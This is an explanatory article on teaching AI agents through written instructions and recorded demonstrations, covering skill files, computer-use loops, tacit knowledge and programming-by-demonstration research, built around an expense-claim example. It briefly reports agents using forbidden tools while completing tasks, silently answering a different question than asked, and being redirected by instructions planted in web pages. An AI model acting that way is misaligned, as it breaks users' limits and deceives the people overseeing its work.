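# Teaching AI agents by instruction and by demonstration: skill files, user competence and oversight

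## How people tell AI agents what to do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using software tools, with some independence from the person who set it. Agents write and test programs, sort email and fill in forms on websites. People have mostly told them what to do in words, by typing or speaking a request or by keeping a file of rules that the agent reads before it starts.

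In the summer of 2026, two of the largest AI companies added another way to instruct agents, by demonstration. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the agent Codex, released Record & Replay on 18 June, according to Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began rolling out a similar feature in July, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). With either product, the user performs a task on her screen while the software records it. A model then turns the recording into a skill file, a text file of directions for that kind of task. Anthropic's *Release notes* list an earlier recorder, for browser tasks, in December 2025.

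How much can an agent learn from a recording that a written request leaves out, and what does the recording leave out? If the recording ends up as text anyway, in what senses is natural language still the main interface? What must users then be able to do, and how far can they oversee an agent they have taught this way?

### Models, prompts and context windows

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. The weights don't change in ordinary use. Everything the model draws on for an answer comes either from the weights or from its context, the material it is processing at that moment. This is the central lesson of Anthropic's short course for users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

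A prompt is the text that a person gives the model. It is only part of the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares to working memory. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The user's own words are usually a small share of the text in the window. Before the user's first message, the application inserts a system prompt (the developer's instructions), descriptions of the available tools and any notes saved from earlier conversations. Files, search results and screenshots accumulate after that as the work goes on, and the application sends the whole window to the model again at every turn.

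When the context window is nearly full, the application has the model summarize its contents and continues from the summary, which can omit details. Telling an agent everything can also make it less accurate long before the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls any one token less reliably as the number of tokens in the window grows.

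If a user explains a procedure to an agent on Tuesday, the agent won't have it in a new conversation on Thursday unless software saved the explanation and puts it back into the context window. Most of what follows about teaching agents concerns what gets saved, in what form, and when it is put back.

The same Anthropic article defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is an operation such as running a search, opening a file or clicking a button. The surrounding software performs it when the model outputs a request.

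### An expense claim

Suppose an employee files an expense claim through a company portal every month. She has to decide on six values for each claim, and for October they are the ones below. She types one line to her agent, "File my October expense claim."

| Value | What she would enter | In her request? |
|---|---|---|
| Portal | The finance department's site; an older one still accepts logins | No |
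| Cost centre | 4120, the budget that pays for her project | No |
| Date | 14 October, the day she bought a train ticket | Only the month |
| Amount | $86.40 | No |
| Receipt | A PDF attached to an email from the train company | No |
| Approver | Her project lead, who is not her line manager | No |

That one line would be enough for a colleague at the next desk, but it gives the agent only the name of a task and a month. The agent may be able to find some of the rest if it has access to her email and can tell which receipt belongs to a work trip. The cost centre and the approver may well not be written down anywhere it can look.

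Expense claims are a common example in this field. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of how to turn recordings into skill files, opens with the request "submit my reimbursement" and points out that it leaves out which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach and what to check before submission. OpenAI uses the same task to advertise its recorder in *Introducing Record & Replay*. Expense claims make a fair test case because they are dull, frequent and full of local knowledge, and because a mistake costs somebody money but isn't a disaster.

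### How an agent operates a computer

The company portal was built for people, with boxes and menus and a submit button. An agent can use it through computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The mechanism, as Anthropic's *Computer use tool* sets it out for developers, is a loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of permitted actions. Anthropic's list has 17, among them taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen.
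2. The model replies with the action it has selected. The first is often a screenshot.
3. The application performs the action and returns the result, in this case an image of the portal's login page or form.
4. From that image the model selects the next action, for example a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down, or typing "86.40" into the box that the last click selected.
5. The application carries that out and reports back, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with ordinary text and no further action.

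OpenAI's *Computer use* described essentially the same loop in its June 2026 version. In both designs, the model only sends requests, and a separate program controls whether they are executed, so that program is the natural place for a person to step in. Claude can return several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to check before each action rather than once per reply. Otherwise, the agent could fill in a box and press submit before the person checks again.

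Anthropic warns of three weaknesses in this loop. Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, it can have trouble with dropdown menus and scrollbars, and instructions planted in a web page may override the user's. An expense portal would typically list its cost centres in a dropdown. If the agent picks 4210 instead of 4120, the form will probably accept it, and the next screenshot will look as though the step had worked.

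Looking at the screen doesn't supply the information missing from the request either. A screenshot of the form shows the agent that it must choose from perhaps forty cost centres, but not which one pays for this employee's train tickets.

OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate interfaces such as forms by writing short programs, since one program can combine many actions with loops and conditions. It keeps click-by-click control as an alternative. An agent that has learned a task from a person's clicks may therefore do it later by writing a program instead.

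### Four ways of shaping what an agent does

The employee's one-line request is a **one-off instruction**. She could improve it by typing out all six values, and that would probably be enough for October. But the values would be available only in that conversation, so she would have to type them again in November.

A **standing instruction**, such as "Charge my travel to cost centre 4120 unless I say otherwise", saves the employee from retyping the same request. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, distinguishes global instructions, which apply to every session, from project instructions, which apply inside one project. On enterprise plans, an administrator can also add instructions for the whole organisation. The model receives all of these whatever the task, so the line about cost centres is in its context window even when the employee asks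 for help with a slide deck. The software loads a skill file, by contrast, only when a task seems to call for it.

In a **demonstration**, the user performs the task instead of writing directions for it. For example, she files her October claim while the software records her, and a model works out the procedure from what she did. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* recommends this for work that is repetitive, depends on the user's preferences, or "is easier to show than to describe in a prompt". Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* suggests that the user also talk through the work, because this can supply reasons that the screen does not show.

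**Training** changes the model itself. In the most common version, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model many examples and adjust its weights so that its output comes closer to them. The change applies to every conversation with that model and takes up no room in the context window. It is also very hard to inspect, and nobody can find the number 4120 in the weights and correct it.

These categories overlap. A person supplies a demonstration, and a developer can then use it to train a model. Written prompts can also include demonstrations. Developers often paste a few worked examples into a prompt, which is called few-shot prompting, and Anthropic strongly recommends it. Skill files can be made without a recording, since a Claude Cowork user can work through a task in conversation and then ask Claude to turn the whole thing into a skill. It helps to distinguish what the person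 provided (words or a performance) from where it ended up (in text that the model reads or in its weights).

### What a user's recording changes

Today's tools normally turn a user's demonstration into text for the model to read, without changing the model itself. OpenAI describes the finished skill as "reusable context for the task". In its experiments, *Work2Skill* appends the skill's text to the end of the system prompt, and the model that carries out the task never has access to the original recording. Vaughan notes that the skills OpenAI's recorder produces follow an open standard that several companies' agents can read, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A lesson stored in the weights of one company's model could not be moved to another company's model this way.

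If the file names the wrong approver, the employee can open it and fix the line. She can also delete the file, and a new conversation will then proceed as though she had never recorded anything. However, the agent may not follow the file, because everything else in its context window also influences what it does.

Developers have long collected demonstrations in bulk to train models. For *OpenCUA* (2025), researchers recruited people through crowd-working platforms and annotation companies to record themselves doing computer tasks. The recording program captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the labels that applications attach to their buttons and boxes. The researchers then converted the recordings into sequences of screen states and actions for training. They accepted recordings that contained mistakes, arguing that a model trained only on perfect runs has little chance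 to learn how to notice a mistake and recover. OpenAI, by contrast, advises users making a single recording to keep it short, complete and confined to the task.

Other projects get their data without recruiting anyone. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) reports converting 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.52 million training steps. Fortune (April 2026) reported that Meta would track its employees' screens and keystrokes to help its models with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A memo told staff that they could contribute just by doing their daily work. By September Meta had suspended the programme, after workers protested and an internal leak exposed some of the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The data was meant to improve the models' general ability to use computers, not to teach an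 agent how a particular employee does her job.

More demonstrations do not always make a better model. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of UI-TARS 7B, a small computer-use model, on AgentNet, the OpenCUA project's collection of 22,500 human recordings. The model's success rate on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training the same model on examples drawn from 93,000 machine-generated runs raised the rate to 45.0%. This is weak evidence about human recordings in general, because it covers one small model and comes from the group that built the machine-generated dataset. But it does illustrate that bad training can harm a model's performance across many tasks, whereas a faulty skill file for expense claims affects only those claims and perhaps a few other tasks that load it by mistake.

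The same demonstration can serve as a worked example in an agent's context window or as training data. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 53,000 sequences of actions from online videos of people using computers. They used some as worked examples and the collection as training data, and both uses improved the agents they tested.

A user's own material may also end up in training, though more slowly. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that it may train models on content from individual ChatGPT and Codex users unless they opt out. Anthropic uses consumer chats and coding sessions for training if the user allows it, with an exception for conversations flagged for safety review, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. By default, neither company trains on business customers' data. If the employee works from a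 personal account, something from her session might contribute to a later model that millions of people use, but her own agent would still need the skill file to know about cost centre 4120.

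## What instructions in words leave out

The employee could have typed out everything that "File my October expense claim" left unsaid. The case for recording tasks instead is that people often can't or don't put a procedure into words, and that agents handle incomplete instructions badly. Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) make both points in *ALLOY*, which presents a tool that learns web tasks from demonstrations. They write that people have "muscle memory" for their routine web tasks and find it demanding to describe those tasks in a prompt. Agents, they add, aim to complete a task rather than to do it the way the user prefers, so one might book the cheapest flight for somebody who likes to fly direct.

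Spelled out, this articulation argument has four steps:

1. Much of what people know about doing a task is tacit, which means that they can do it but can't explain how.
2. People describe even what they can explain vaguely.
3. An agent fills the gaps with average behaviour, roughly whatever its training has made most likely.
4. So the result differs from what this particular user wanted.

### Is office knowledge tacit?

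The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His standard example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while she attends to the ride as a whole, and she may not know how she keeps her balance, or may be quite wrong about it. If she focused on the separate movements, she would ride worse. Recognising faces is similar. We can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, but any description we gave of her would fit millions of other people.

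Polanyi thought such knowledge could be partly uncovered, since studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill. More generally, he argued that every lesson depends on the pupil's intelligence, because instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to fill by thinking. Pointing at an example leaves a gap too, so demonstrations have the same problem.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player learns them all by heart and still plays badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another rule about applying rules wouldn't help, because he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, similarly points out that to follow instructions that mention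 a screwdriver, you must already know how to use one. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, has questioned whether knowing how to do something and knowing facts are really two types of knowledge, but either way a rule doesn't help someone who can't apply it.

But an agent filing an expense claim differs from the poor chess player because it can already read a form and fill in a box. Most of what it lacks is factual, such as the number 4120, and easy to state. Ryle held that one can always explain a skilled performance "in principle, if not in practice". He added that advising takes other abilities, including abstracting and expressing oneself, and that a person may act well without them. An employee who files faultless claims might therefore write a poor guide to filing them.

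The sociologist Harry Collins's idea of "relational" tacit knowledge describes her problem better. This is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separates it from what our bodies can do (balancing on the bicycle) and what we know as members of a society. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that the other person needs telling.

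Knowledge left out of instructions can cause a lot of trouble. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that their sapphire crystals kept vibrating for far longer than any Western laboratory could reproduce. A Glasgow team matched the result only in 1999, after the two groups had spent weeks in each other's laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes part of the delay to tacit knowledge. Sometimes an expert doesn't realise what to mention and a newcomer doesn't know what to ask, and watching each other work solves this. An expert may also do something a certain way without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. These two cases are probably the best argument for showing an agent a task instead of describing it.

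Questions can also bring out what experts omit. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) starts from the observation that experts tend to leave things out when describing a task because their knowledge has become automatic. The study filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open the airway, then interviewed them step by step to measure how much more detail the questions brought out.

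The employee's cost centre and approver are relational knowledge. She could state either in a few words, but she doesn't because everyone around her knows them. How to judge whether a $90 dinner with a client looks reasonable is harder to spell out, and may be social knowledge. For most office work, though, the premise that people can't say how they do it should be weakened to say that they don't think to. The weaker premise is still enough to support the argument.

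### How people describe tasks

Some of the most direct evidence of vagueness in instructions comes from *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked 58 people, 41 of them non-programmers, how they would tell a phone agent to do an everyday task that depended on a condition, such as playing different music at different times of day. The researchers presented the tasks mostly in pictures, so that participants had to find their own words, and gave everyone an example with clearly defined conditions.

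A third of the people who worked without seeing an app still used an unclear concept. One wrote "If it is daytime, play upbeat music", which doesn't specify when daytime ends. Other participants saw a screenshot of a relevant app, with arrows pointing to the information they needed, and only 9% of them used an unclear concept. People who could see a clock were more likely to write "before 7 pm".

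Participants also tended to leave out what to do when a condition was false. Of 39 descriptions, 18% lacked a needed instruction for this case, and another 33% left it for the listener to infer. For example, someone asked for an Uber if public transport was more than half a mile away, without saying what to do if it was closer. The sample is small, and the researchers had discarded 19% of the responses for reasons such as lack of effort, but the difference between 33% and 9% was statistically significant.

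They then built PUMICE, an Android agent that asks about whatever it can't interpret. A session goes like this:

1. The user says, "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino." PUMICE recognises a condition and an action but marks both as unknown.
2. It asks how to tell whether it's hot. The user answers that it is hot above 85 degrees Fahrenheit.
3. It asks how to find the temperature. The user opens a weather app and points to the reading, while PUMICE highlights the items on the screen that could be temperatures.
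4. It asks how to order the drink, and the user demonstrates in the Starbucks app. PUMICE works out that the drink is a parameter, a value that can change from one use to the next.
5. It asks what to do if it isn't hot. The user says to order a hot latte, and doesn't have to demonstrate again.

PUMICE stores what it has learned. If the user later mentions a hot oven, it prompts her to confirm whether "hot" means the same as before, and she can give a new threshold. In this design, the user describes the structure of the task in words and demonstrates the parts her description left unclear.

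Ten people tried PUMICE in a lab. Six had never programmed or had used only tools such as Excel functions. After a five-minute tutorial, each participant taught it four tasks, one of which was to book a hotel room if it was cheap and otherwise call an Uber home. All ten completed all four tasks, taking 19 to 25 minutes in total. Non-programmers took about a minute longer on average than programmers, but the difference was not significant. Participants rated PUMICE 6.2 out of 7 for ease of use and 6.9 for usefulness.

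The study had no control condition, so it can't show whether combining conversation and demonstration works better than either alone. The tutorial also encouraged participants to explain new concepts through things they could find in apps, which probably helped. One participant said he could do a task himself "with 5 taps".

Another participant thought PUMICE should "just know" how to check the weather, and a current agent would. Today's models can also interpret "weekend", which the 2019 participants wrongly expected their phones to do. But an agent can't tell from general knowledge what a particular person means by a cheap hotel room.

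People still leave things out when they write to newer agents. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches for documents and writes a report with citations. They found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final version contained information that the first lacked. The first version lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample includes only reworded questions, so it can't show how often people omit things in general. Some of the researchers may also have learned the right term only from the first answer, in which case they couldn't have included it in the original question.

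### What agents do with the gaps

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the questions in three standard test sets and gave both versions to three agents. Without the details, the agents took a smaller share of their search terms from the user's question. A larger share had no traceable source in the question, earlier searches or the documents retrieved so far. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training. This is indirect evidence for "average behaviour", but it fits how a model works.

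The agents mostly gave no sign that anything was missing. Their answers met fewer of the original question's requirements, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A user who checked the sources would therefore not have discovered that the agent had answered a somewhat different question.

Whether that matters depends on how unusual the user is. The usual choice will suit the employee on most points, such as attaching the receipt as a PDF, but not on the approver, because most people's claims go to their line manager and hers don't. Removing limits or technical terms from the research questions clearly did harm, while removing stated preferences generally did less, often too little to be statistically significant. That is a problem for an argument that relies on personal preference, although the scoring may just have been poor at detecting preferences.

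Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the harm done by ambiguous or incomplete instructions on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs. They wrote out each task in full, then made versions in which the goal, the context (such as which inputs to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted the tasks in a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the results for missing information. The last column shows the estimated results if somebody had answered the agents' questions.

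| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero is partly due to the study's design. The researchers put forbidden tools within the agents' reach, and in that condition the request did not tell the agents to avoid them. A new employee might well have used them too. Still, an agent that finishes the job while breaking a rule is harder to catch than one that gets stuck.

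In the top row, where the instructions were complete, the same agents succeeded about three times in four, so the evidence counts against incomplete instructions rather than against instructions in words. However, *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that stating every requirement did not consistently help, because models follow long lists imperfectly and requirements can conflict. Lauren Eve Cantor also observes, in *How to create skills using screen recordings*, an article in the newsletter Verses Over Variables, that writing down a twelve-step workflow with all its exceptions can take longer than doing it.

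### Three replies

Models can infer some of what instructions leave out, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, and newer models presumably do better. But incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to get worse results after a change of model or wording. A model that does well on well-specified tasks may still guess poorly on others. Of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, the two from OpenAI did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth when something was unclear. Models can fill gaps that a well-informed stranger could fill, such as what a weekend is or that a claim needs a receipt, but they can't infer the number 4120.

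Agents can also ask clarifying questions. The table suggests that this would help most with missing goals, somewhat with missing context and hardly at all with missing constraints. These figures are estimates, because no user replied during the runs. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the agent's average result under complete instructions, which assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing.

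The limiting factor was that agents seldom asked questions. They asked in about 10% of runs under three of the four harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools) and in 27% under the fourth. An agent tends to stop when its instructions leave out a goal, but not when they leave out a prohibition. On the expense portal, an agent might well ask what to enter in an empty "cost centre" box, but it has no reason to ask about the approver if the portal has already filled in the line manager's name.

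Asking more questions doesn't always help, either. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that extra questions often brought no improvement or made results worse, while taking more of the user's time. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user could answer did as well as GPT-5, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) applies a similar idea to image requests, valuing each question by how much its answer is expected to improve the result. Both studies used simulated users, and the one in the image study had the complete specification, which a real person often won't have.

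The third reply is that **email and files supply the missing facts**. They can supply only what somebody has recorded, such as the details in the train company's email. September's claim would show which cost centre the employee used then, but not whether October's trip was for the same project. Searching also takes more tokens. In *AM-Bench*, agents used about 67,000 more per run when context was unclear or missing than when they had full instructions, and they still succeeded far less often. The researchers had put misleading sources alongside the right ones, much as they would appear in a real inbox.

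None of these replies helps much with an unwritten local rule if the agent can keep working without it. The employee has to supply the rule herself, by stating it or by following it while the software records her.

### What words do better

Stating some of these rules is the only practical way to teach them. As Li and colleagues observed when they designed PUMICE, a demonstration shows what a user does, but not why she does it or what she would want in other circumstances. Each of the following can be stated in one line.

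| What words can convey | What the employee might write |
|---|---|
| A goal | "Get my October train fare reimbursed before the end of November." |
| A prohibition | "Never use the old portal, even though it still accepts logins." |
| A condition | "If a fare is over $200, attach the travel approval too." |
| An exception | "Charge my travel to 4120, except for client visits, which go to the client's project." |
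| A reason | "My project lead approves these because her budget pays for them." |
| A case that has not yet occurred | "If I ever pay in euros, use the exchange rate on the day of purchase." |

The prohibition is the clearest case, because an employee who avoids the old portal on principle and one who has never heard of it would produce identical recordings. Huang and colleagues advise users to state prohibitions first, because agents rarely ask about them. Reasons are useful because they apply to situations the writer never thought of. If the employee moves to another project, an agent that knows why her project lead approves her claims can work out that the approver should change.

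Cantor found the same when she made a recording with spoken commentary and had a model turn it into a document. By her account in Verses Over Variables, the strongest sections covered things that never appeared on the screen, such as the inputs she needed before starting, and came entirely from her commentary. She also raises an objection to her method: writing out a procedure yourself is how you discover which steps are rules and which are habits. An employee who writes "file the claim on the last Friday of the month" has to work out whether that is the finance department's deadline or just when she usually files it.

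## What a demonstration leaves open

If the employee records her October claim instead of describing it, she no longer has to think of everything the agent doesn't know. The recording will include cost centre 4120 and the project lead's name even if she would have forgotten to mention them. But the agent has to file November's claim, and the recording doesn't show which parts of October's it should repeat.

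Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the name programming by demonstration, which means creating a program by performing a task instead of writing code. *PYGMALION* (Smith, 1975) presented the first such system, and *Watch What I Do* (1993), a well-known collection, describes 18 of them. The appeal, as its editor Allen Cypher explains in the introduction, is that knowing how to perform a task on a computer should be enough to create a program for it.

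### Copying and generalising

The simplest way to automate a task from a recording is a macro recorder, which replays the same keystrokes and clicks in the same order. Cypher considers them "too literal". In his example, a user records herself dragging an advertisement onto the icon of a backup disk. By the time she replays the macro, the icons have moved, so it drags her list of phone numbers into a price list folder. Programming by demonstration is supposed to produce a general procedure, such as copying this month's advertisement wherever its icon is.

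The field used to be called programming by example, and Halbert's *Programming by Example* (1984) sums up the method as "Do What I Did." Participants at a 1992 workshop changed the name to "programming by demonstration" because newcomers understood "demonstration" more readily. Some people still use "by example" for software that works only from the states before and after a change. For example, Editing by Example, a system from 1985, compared a text with the user's edited version and looked for a program that would turn one into the other, without using the steps the user had taken.

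Factories have long taught robots by demonstration too. Halbert describes programmers who moved a robot's arm by hand, or steered it from a control panel, while the robot stored the movements. The stored movements are close to a macro. In modern imitation learning, researchers usually train a model on many demonstrations until it can produce suitable movements from the robot's sensor readings. The model's weights then hold what the robot has learned, so imitation learning is more like the bulk training of computer-use models than like making a skill file from one recording.

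### One claim, 729 procedures

Suppose a user creates a file called expenses.doc and opens it. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, point out that software could learn from this either to "open the file named expenses.doc" or to "open the most recently created file". Both actions fit the demonstration, but only one will open the right file next month.

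Halbert had already distinguished three roles that a value in a recording can play. It may be a constant, a placeholder that the user will want to replace each time, or something the user chose because of a property, such as being the first item in a list. In the last case, the program needs a description of how to find the value.

Suppose each of the six values in the expense claim could be fixed, supplied by the user each time, or derived from another value, such as the total printed on a receipt. One demonstration then fits 3⁶ = 729 procedures.

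In November, the employee records a second claim. Her project lead is on leave, so the lead's deputy approves it.

| Value | October | November | Possible roles after October | Possible roles after November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | Finance department's site | The same | 3 | 3 |
| Cost centre | 4120 | 4120 | 3 | 3 |
| Date | 14 October | 11 November | 3 | 2 |
| Amount | $86.40 | $52.00 | 3 | 2 |
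| Receipt | October's PDF | November's PDF | 3 | 2 |
| Approver | Project lead | Deputy | 3 | 2 |
| **Procedures that fit** | | | **729** | **144** |

Four values differ between the two demonstrations, so they can't be fixed, and each must be either supplied by her or derived by the agent. The portal and the cost centre could still have any of the three roles, because a value that she supplies or the agent derives can be the same both times. That leaves 2⁴ × 3² = 144 possible procedures.

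Further recordings may not help much. If the portal and cost centre never change, 144 procedures will still fit however many claims she records. No recording can rule out "supplied by the user", since she could have chosen any value that appears. Even if all six values had changed in November, 2⁶ = 64 procedures would still fit.

She could rule out all but one of the 729 procedures with one sentence: "Always use the finance department's site and cost centre 4120, take the date and amount from the receipt, and ask me for the receipt and the approver."

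In practice, the same value can play different roles for different people. For *CoScripter*, Leshed, Haber and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of a large corporation about the procedures they followed at work. One employee usually travelled to the same destination, while another flew to many. In a recording of the travel booking system, the destination would therefore be a fixed value for the first and a parameter for the second, but nothing on the form would show which it was.

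The figure of 729 is too low in one respect, because "derived" covers many different rules. Cypher gives the example of a user who selects "Re: meeting next week" in an email. She might want the subject, the first four words of the subject, any subject that begins with "Re:", or any subject about next week's meeting. The count also leaves out differences in the order of steps and in what to do when something goes wrong.

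In another respect 729 is too high, since most of those procedures are silly. Nobody would want to date every claim 14 October, for example. But software can reject that procedure after one recording only if it has some knowledge of expense claims that isn't in the recording.

### Ruling out the wrong procedures

Software can keep track of the possibilities with a **version space**, the set of candidate procedures that fit the demonstrations so far. Each new demonstration removes the candidates that would have done something different. Tom Mitchell introduced the method in the 1980s for learning to classify things. Lau and colleagues extended it to learning procedures and used it in SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits.

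Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, in *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, describe a user who wants to delete every comment from the code of a web page:

1. She moves the cursor 19 characters forward, to the start of the first comment. It is now just after the word "sample" and just before the four characters that open a comment.
2. SMARTedit keeps every explanation that fits. She may have wanted column 19, or the position after "sample", or the position before the comment.
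3. She deletes the comment and asks SMARTedit to continue. It correctly moves to the next comment, but gives this guess a probability of only 40%.
4. The second comment is in a different column and follows a different word, so those explanations drop out. SMARTedit predicts the move to the third comment with 100% probability.

Even at 100%, SMARTedit has four explanations left. The user may have been looking for the first one, two, three or all four of the characters that open a comment. On this page, all four searches lead to the same place. If an ordinary formatting tag came next, the one-character search would stop there instead, because the tag starts with the same angle bracket.

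Most of the 144 procedures for the expense claim could likewise give the same results for months. For example, "send it to this person" and "send it to whoever leads my project" have the same recipient until the employee changes projects. By then she has probably stopped checking the claims closely.

Storing the candidates is easy. If each value's role doesn't depend on the others, the software can keep three possibilities for each of the six values, 18 in all, and combine them only when needed. Lau and colleagues call this an independent join.

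Getting enough demonstrations is much harder. Lau and colleagues cite a standard result from learning theory, which says that the number of examples *m* is large enough if

*m* > (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

Here |*H*| is the number of candidate procedures, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk she accepts of getting a procedure with a higher error rate. Suppose the employee wants to be 95% sure that every procedure consistent with her demonstrations will get at least 90% of her claims right. With 729 candidates, the formula gives 96 demonstrations, which would take eight years at one claim a month.

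This is a worst-case guarantee, and SMARTedit did far better on the tasks its designers tried, needing only one to three demonstrations. It needed so few because they had limited it to edits that people plausibly make and could tell it which were more likely. For example, a user moving through a web page's code is more likely to want the next table than the point exactly 634 characters ahead. In the designers' small user study, people didn't want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds of a task. With so few examples, the software has to rely mostly on its prior assumptions to choose what the user meant.

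### Five hard cases

Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby write in *Characterizing PBD Systems* that someone teaching by demonstration should show all her work, be consistent, make no mistakes and do nothing irrelevant. People doing their ordinary work often break these rules, and a recording would miss some things even if they followed every rule.

A demonstration doesn't show what the user would have done in a different case. The employee attaches a travel approval to any claim over $200, but her October fare was $86.40, so the recording doesn't include that step. Smith's program Pygmalion had the same difficulty in 1975. His later chapter, also called *Pygmalion*, shows how a user would teach the program to calculate factorials (the factorial of 6 is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The user works through the calculation for 6. The program has to stop multiplying when it reaches 1, so she has to insert a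 test for whether the number is 1, even though she can see that 6 isn't. Pygmalion records what she does when the number isn't 1. When the calculation reaches 1, the program has no recorded step for that case, so it stops and asks her what to do.

Smith admits that this relies on the kind of planning that only experienced programmers are good at. Tinker, a later system, let the user deal with each case as it came up. If she did something that didn't match her earlier demonstrations, it prompted her for a condition that would distinguish the two cases.

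Without that question, many rules would still be possible after a second recording. Suppose the employee buys a $240 ticket in March and attaches the approval. Her recordings now fit any threshold from $86.40 up to $240. They also fit rules that have nothing to do with price, such as attaching an approval for every overnight trip. Cypher notes that the way a user decides between branches is almost always hidden in her head.

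Cypher and colleagues imagine a user who wants to demonstrate how to make text bold and italic but picks text that is already bold. She only makes it italic, so the software has no reason to include the bold command. Similarly, the employee might check her bank statement over breakfast to make sure the train company hasn't refunded her ticket, then start recording at her desk. The recording would not include that check, so an agent that followed it would claim even for refunded tickets. If the portal had filled in cost centre 4120 from her last claim, she would leave that box alone, and the action log would have no entry for it.

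**A slip.** She picks 4210 by mistake, notices and changes it to 4120. A macro would repeat both choices. SMARTedit handles small slips like this well, because it compares the state of the document before and after each edit, so a typing error that the user fixes straight away disappears. But suppose she submits the claim with the wrong amount, withdraws it and submits it again. Each of those is a complete action with a visible result, and a naive learner could conclude that every claim needs submitting twice. (Whether her pressing "submit" gives the agent permission to do so at all is a separate question about oversight.)

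Before starting a new claim, she always opens the previous one, which may be a habit with no purpose. Cypher and colleagues warn that software may find it difficult to detect and ignore irrelevant actions. But deleting every step that changes nothing isn't safe, because looking at the old claim may be how she avoids claiming for the same ticket twice. She may not know this herself. Collins's account of the sapphire measurements raises the possibility that experts do something that matters without realising it.

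A demonstration doesn't capture a rule such as "never use the old portal", because following the rule leaves nothing to record. Cypher and colleagues similarly note that, with shapes on a screen, it is difficult to demonstrate that you selected an object because it is *not* red.

The usual remedy in machine learning is a negative example, a case marked as wrong. In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers and McDaniel describe Gamut, their system for building games by demonstration, in which the user could press a button labelled "Stop That" when the game did something it shouldn't. Users of another system, InferenceBear, had to point out negative examples explicitly and found the idea difficult to understand.

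The employee could stop her agent in the same way if it opened the old portal. But the agent would have to open the portal first, and her interruption wouldn't show whether she objected to the site, the timing or something on the page. That is a poor way to teach a prohibition if breaking it once does real damage. An experimental system called Turvy let users talk while they demonstrated, so they could say that they had chosen an object because it wasn't red.

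### How much should the software guess?

The user or the software has to supply the information that a recording lacks. Myers and McDaniel had built more than a dozen systems over fifteen years, and these divided that work in very different ways.

Topaz, which automates work in a drawing editor, leaves almost all the generalizing to the user. She records a script, then uses dialogue boxes to specify how it should choose each object in future. Topaz guesses so little that it is rarely wrong, but she has to work out how to express what she wants.

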